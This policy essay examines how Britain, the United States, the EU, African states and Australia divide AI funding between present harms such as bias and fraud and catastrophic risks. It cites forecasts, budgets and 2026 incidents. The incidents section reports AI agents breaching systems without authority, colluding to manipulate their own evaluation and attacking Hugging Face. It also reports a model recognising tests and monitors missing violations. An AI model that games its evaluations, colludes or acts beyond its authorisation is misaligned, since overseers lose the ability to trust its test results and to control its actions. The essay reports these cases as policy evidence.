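In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. The challenge ended the following month. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts its funding at just over £465,000, shared among four projects. That is less than three days of AISI's 2025-26 budget. All four projects found some bias in the systems they examined. One gave language models near-identical CVs with different names and found that the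 models' rankings varied by race and sex. In the report, DSIT hopes that the findings will inform later work but names no successor fund.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, warned in Fortune (2025) that the narrower remit could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The funding record supports him on bias. But the new remit also added fraud and child sexual abuse, so the change did not favor only catastrophic risks. The AI Security Institute also still studies some social effects. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published, covers both tests of whether models can copy themselves and the finding that over a third of British people have used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

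The timing also counts against the idea that the two camps are simply competing with each other. Days before Kyle's announcement, governments at the Paris AI summit had moved away from existential risk, a change that the Brookings article welcomed. Governments gave less priority to both bias and extinction risk in the same week, while ministers talked about growth and national security.

### Has any government moved money between the two?

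No clear case has come to light of spending on catastrophic risks taking money from present harms. Neither Kyle's letter nor the press release gives a figure for money moved when AISI dropped bias. The £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget was additional money, and ministers did not say they had cut a programme on present harms to pay for it. The EU's AI Office started with money from other programmes, but it also coordinates the rules on present harms.

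The Treasury could have spent even additional money on something else, but whether that takes money from present harms depends on what it would probably have funded instead. Police forces in England and Wales, which deal with much AI-assisted fraud, receive roughly £20 billion a year, about two hundred times what AISI will get annually after the increase. Closing AISI and giving them the savings would barely change their budgets, and there is no sign that ministers would spend the money on research into biased software.

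Competition is probably stronger for skilled engineers and legislative time, which money can't quickly expand. An engineer who can test a frontier model for bias could usually test whether it helps with cyberattacks instead, and a parliamentary committee can examine only a limited number of bills in a session. Mollick's complaint about attention is more convincing here than in the surveys, but nobody seems to have measured how officials divide their time.

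### Measures that serve both kinds of risk

The conflict also depends on what governments buy.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated scams or unfair decisions, if small cases count | Reveals near misses, such as a system leaving its test environment |
| Model testing | Finds help with fraud and biased advice | Finds help with weapons and an ability to evade control |
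| Cyber defence | Protects firms and hospitals now | Makes a national outage less likely |
| Refunds for scam victims | Direct help | None |
| Audits of hiring software | Finds discrimination | Very little |
| Research on controlling far more capable systems | Some, as today's agents already escape test environments | The main purpose |

Testing has the strongest case for addressing both catastrophic risks and present harms, because much of the cost is getting access to a model and building a team that can examine it. AISI's criminal-misuse researchers, for example, asked several models a large set of questions about committing crimes, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The same method works for questions about pathogens, with different experts writing the questions. Once a team has this setup, a bias test is fairly cheap to add, so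 dropping bias looks more like a choice about the institute's purpose than a way to save money.

Incident reporting helps with both catastrophic risks and present harms only if the law sets a low enough threshold. California's reporting duty covers serious safety incidents at the largest developers, so a recruiter's software that wrongly rejects older applicants would not trigger it. A register that accepted both kinds of report would need more staff, and companies would resist having to report more incidents.

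### Present harms as a cause of later catastrophe

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explained in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) how that could work without assuming human-level AI. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond, without being one itself. War between great powers is the standard example.

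Several of the routes they describe involve shifts of power. Rivalry over AI could push states to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Large companies can become hard to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. AI surveillance also gives governments more power over their citizens. Other routes involve information, including disinformation and polarisation.

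Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of the effect. The effect would have to be large to change a budget by itself. An AI-aided attack with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 1% of Britons has an expected cost of £1.36 billion a year. A £100 million yearly programme against disinformation would have to cut that risk by more than 7% to justify its cost through catastrophe prevention alone. A 1% cut would justify about a seventh of the cost, and the programme's present benefits would have to justify the rest.

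The argument also favours addressing some present harms over others. Surveillance and an arms race are plausibly linked to catastrophe, while a biased loan decision has a much weaker link. Someone refused a loan because of their race deserves a remedy even if it does nothing to prevent extinction, so ministers shouldn't fund work on present harms only when it has a link to catastrophe.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

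In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a way for people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risks to cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Their best precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies could accept.

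A campaigner against AI discrimination and a researcher worried about losing control of AI could both support giving AISI a legal right to inspect models. Stix and Maas warn that if the two camps quarrel in public instead, policymakers may treat them as rival interest groups and ignore both.

Their historical evidence is mixed. They cite the nanotechnology community, whose public feud in 2003 led to a caricature of the field. But that December Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research, so the feud did not stop the funding, though it may have affected work on safety. They also cite the scientists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so their success is better evidence for the value of a united front than for agreement between people with different reasons.

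The approach should work best for powers and facilities that both camps can use, such as access to models. It helps less in deciding what inspectors should test first. If AISI has time for only one more study before a model's release, it must choose between studying career advice and studying self-replication, and the camps' differing reasons matter again.

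## Do time horizons explain which AI risks governments fund?

Time horizons help to explain why Britain funds work on catastrophic AI risks more generously than the United States does, but they explain little else. If time horizons explained funding more widely, governments with multi-year budgets, safe majorities and good foresight would spend the most on these risks, and every government would shift towards present harms as an election approached. The table compares six governments on each point. The ratings for competition and foresight are rough judgements.

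| Government | Planning horizon | Electoral competition | Foresight capacity | Spending on present AI harms | Spending on catastrophic AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Election by August 2029; AISI budget to March 2030 | High | Strong | Hidden in police and regulators' budgets | AISI: £60 million a year, probably rising to £100 million |
| US | Presidential election in 2028; budgets set yearly | High | Weaker since 2025 | Hidden in general budgets | Testing centre: $15 million a year, plus unknown defence work |
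| EU | Parliamentary election in 2029; seven-year budget ends in 2027 | Moderate | Moderate | Hidden in national budgets | AI Office: €46.5 million at the start, for all its duties |
| China | Plan to 2030; city leaders often move on within four years | None | Large planning system | Not published | Not published |
| Singapore | Research budget to 2030 | Low | Strong | Free testing tools; cost not published | Safety institute: perhaps S$10 million a year, shared with other work |
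| UAE | Plans to 2031 and 2071 | Very low | Moderate | Not published | Not published |

No government in the table publishes what it spends on present AI harms. The hypothesis is about how governments divide their money, so outsiders can test only half of it.

### Where the hypothesis fits and where it fails

The closest match is between longer budgets and more research funding. Britain's AISI has a longer budget and far more money than its American counterpart. Foresight capacity fits the same pattern, since the US closed its main foresight group in 2025. But the EU, which had the longest fixed budget of the three, set aside no money for supervising advanced models.

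Electoral safety explains the spending poorly. The governments of Singapore, China and the UAE are the most secure in office of those in the table, but none of them is known to spend as much on these risks, relative to GDP, as Britain.

Britain is the clearest counterexample to the hypothesis because its spending rose as elections approached. Rishi Sunak launched AISI in November 2023, when he had to call an election within fifteen months and his party trailed Labour by nearly twenty points. Labour funded AISI in June 2025, about four years before the latest date for the next election, and increased its funding by half in October 2026, with less than three years left. Sunak may have cared more about his legacy than about votes if he expected to lose, but that can't explain Labour's decisions.

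The sums may be too small for elections to affect them. AISI's £60 million costs each person in Britain less than £1 a year, and few voters will notice it. Jacobs's theory of policy investment concerns costs that people feel, such as higher payroll taxes. The nearest equivalent in AI policy is a binding rule on developers, which would cost companies money and could delay products. Britain has no such rule, so the hypothesis may explain AI law better than it explains research budgets.

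### Working closely with the developers

British ministers have unusually good access to the companies that build advanced AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The meeting took place in late May, a month after the government announced its first £100 million, so it can't explain that funding, but it may well explain why a temporary taskforce became a permanent institute by November.

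The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, but neither is known to spend as much on safety testing as Britain. A host government has more jobs, tax revenue and military advantage to lose by slowing its companies down. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that Britain can count on access to the most advanced systems, and a respected testing institute gives ministers something to offer in return.

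The access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Close ties to the companies also create conflicts of interest. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit.

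Closeness to developers would explain why Britain has a well-funded institute but no binding law. Companies gain more from expert testing that they can control than from a regulator. The EU hosts few frontier developers and has binding rules. California is an exception, since it hosts most of the leading companies and still passed a law on catastrophic risk, although that law mainly requires disclosure.

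### Money and expertise

A government may also neglect catastrophic AI risks because it can't afford the people who understand them. To study the priorities of African governments, Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They read each document in full and rated its tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

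All thirteen countries' strategies scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, four countries medium to high, South Africa medium, and six low. Even the governments that scored higher on safety concentrated on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained attention to what they call structural safety, which includes the concentration of AI-enabled power and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

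They accept that poor countries may reasonably put electricity and health care first, but they don't think scarcity is the whole explanation. Disinformation and surveillance are already hurting Africans, so safety can't wait. They also blame large technology firms for influencing governments' priorities. They think safety policy tilts toward visible harms because these have identifiable victims, create pressure at home and fit existing regulations. Structural risks need international cooperation, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

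The cost of specialists makes this worse. If Kenya spent the same share of its GDP on a testing institute as Britain does, it would have about $2.6 million a year. At $300,000 per specialist, that would pay for eight or nine people and no computing power. Sharing an institute between countries would make more sense than copying AISI.

The ratings also allow a rough check on the role of time horizons, which Iluobe and Selvan did not attempt. Morocco, which has a hereditary king, scored high on safety. Rwanda, whose president has held office since 2000, scored medium to high, and Egypt, whose president has held office since 2014, scored low. Among countries with more competitive elections, Nigeria scored high, Ghana and Kenya medium to high, and Senegal and Zambia low. Scores range from low to high whether or not leaders are secure in office.

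This evidence covers public priorities, not spending. The results can also depend on the choice of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its official statements scored low. Still, a lack of capacity is a convincing reason why most governments have no counterpart to AISI. It can't explain the gap between Britain and the United States, because the United States could easily afford a much larger centre.

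### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Several AI agents entered real computer systems without permission in 2026, and the reactions show how quickly a government can change its priorities. On 18 June an OpenAI agent took information from a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Its standards would require companies to control security throughout a model's development and report misaligned behaviour rapidly, with financial penalties for violations. The laws should start in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*).

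Australia's planned AI crackdown fits poorly with the idea that long horizons produce policy on frontier AI, because Australians elect a government at least every three years. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, by Albanese's own account, the direct harm was also minor. The breach mattered because the victim was the government itself and the cause was an AI agent acting without authority. Evidently, a small incident of a new kind can move a government to act more than large, familiar losses to fraud do.

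Two other sets of incidents involved testing. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. These details come from ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of a letter from AISI. Anthropic described four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

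American politicians reacted less to the July attack than to a warning in September. An Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety led dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere to call for new rules (Thompson 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). One House Democrat wanted to act "with urgency" (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Days later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

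A warning can therefore work as a focusing event, even though the usual definition requires a visible harm. The July attack probably made the warning more believable. But the main federal result within that month was the White House's voluntary accord with the companies, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Nordhaus's theory would predict roughly this outcome five weeks before the midterm elections, but Congress also passes few laws in ordinary years.

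A cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Besides his new cabinet committee and his call for an international agreement, the government has so far offered mostly advice. The AI minister suggested opening a second bank account in case of further attacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

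Britain founded AISI before any of the incidents, so they can't explain why it exists. They may explain part of the October 2026 package, which the Treasury announced after the summer's escapes but a month before the attack on the pensions department. About 40% of the money is for cyber defence and for dealing with AI systems that escape their controls. But about a third is for biosecurity, and there had been no known AI-aided biological attack before the package.

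### A danger within one term of office

Governments may simply be spending more because dangerous AI now looks much closer. AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted give no year.

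Part of their evidence is how much research the companies have handed over to AI. The German summary reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic estimates that its models lead 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from the companies, which benefit when investors think their models are improving quickly.

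The evidence on oversight is more worrying for a government that relies on testing. Anthropic's internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, and people review only about one in two thousand of the records that its automatic monitor flags. In AISI's evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. When the same model monitored another one, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could read the other model's written reasoning. More money for testing will improve safety less if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

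Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, also reports from the letter that the length of hacking task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. AISI stresses in its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, that progress in automating AI research could slow down as well as speed up.

The AI Futures Project, a private group that models AI progress, sharply changed its forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They changed their forecast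 mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

Another panel is far less certain that the change is close. For its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would beat leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) said 2047. The milestone is similar to the AI Futures Project's top-expert AI, so differences in definition explain little of the roughly twenty-year gap between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate, and might give earlier dates now.

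A minister can combine these forecasts. Suppose she gives the short one a quarter of the weight and takes its midpoint, a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028, and gives the rest to the slower panel's view, which she thinks implies a 2% chance. Her combined estimate is 14%, for a date well before the next British election. This is the chance of very capable AI, not of a catastrophe, but it is high enough that a short political horizon is no longer a reason to ignore the subject.

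If the danger now falls within every government's time horizon, their spending should be converging. There is little sign of that yet, although the newest forecasts are less than a month old and budgets take longer to change. Ministers had begun to worry before those forecasts. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told British businesses in April that new models could do hacking work that once needed rare expertise. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the capabilities Labour worried about in its 2024 manifesto have now arrived. Ministers still haven't legislated, so a nearer danger is evidently not enough by itself to make them do so.

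### Why short forecasts can make policy harder

When a danger is near, ministers have more reason to act but fewer useful options, because legislation can be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. A new law that took as long would come too late for systems that arrive in 2027. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes this objection to the head of Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to start with transparency rules and then write stronger ones based on the evidence, but he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which would leave hardly any time for a second law.

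Research has the same problem. Suppose a programme needs five years to produce a reliable method of controlling advanced systems, but those systems arrive in two. The programme would protect nobody for the next three years, and it never would if people permanently lost control in that time. A government that believes the shortest forecasts should therefore move money from basic research and training to measures that work within months, such as security at AI companies, access for testers and incident reporting. A short-sighted government might spend its money similarly, but for a different reason.

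Short forecasts also increase pressure for drastic steps. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reports that violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A ban might be right if the forecasts are right, but it would impose a very large immediate cost for a benefit that experts dispute. The pension cases suggest that politicians rarely accept such a trade-off unless they broadly agree on the benefit.

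Forecasts that change quickly make agreement harder still. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts barely changed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, but the group made a large revision three months later. None of its August models had given even a 4% chance to the speed-up it inferred from METR's report. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a minister who had justified a law by the August date would already have to explain why it was wrong. If 2027 passes without a dramatic change, opponents will use that against every later warning.

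Some spending makes sense whichever forecast is right. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) discusses "radical optionality", which means building the capacity to act before anyone knows which action will be necessary. The strategy includes better testing, stronger protection for the models, and more money for AISI and its American counterpart to hire technical staff. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in preferring this to a pause. The approach is still sensible for a government that doesn't know whether to plan for 2027 or 2047, because skilled testers will be useful either way. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide when to use that capacity, and companies will lobby hardest then.

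International agreements are slower than any of these measures. Burnham wants a G20 compact on AI, but the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could overtake the best human researchers before the summit.

### What six governments can't settle

Britain had money, expertise, foresight staff, a four-year budget settlement and close contact with developers at the same time. Any of these could have produced a large AISI, and so could Sunak's personal interest. Comparing Britain with the United States rules out expertise and access to the companies as explanations, since both countries have them. But the two countries differ in their constitutions, their parties and the size of their defence research, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer budget.

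Secret spending could overturn even that comparison. AISI's £60 million is about $78 million, or $63 million more than the American testing centre receives. The Pentagon and the nuclear laboratories could close that gap by secretly spending less than 0.01% of the American defence budget on catastrophic AI risks. Matching Britain relative to GDP would take roughly $600 million a year, which would be harder to hide.

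Figures for spending on present harms are missing almost everywhere, which matters more than the secrecy. A government with a large AISI might also be spending ten times as much on fighting AI-assisted fraud, or almost nothing, and these two cases would have very different implications for the hypothesis. Treasuries could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking police forces and regulators to estimate the share of their work that involves AI. The estimates would be rough, but researchers could use them to follow one country through several elections, which would be a better test than comparing six very different governments once.
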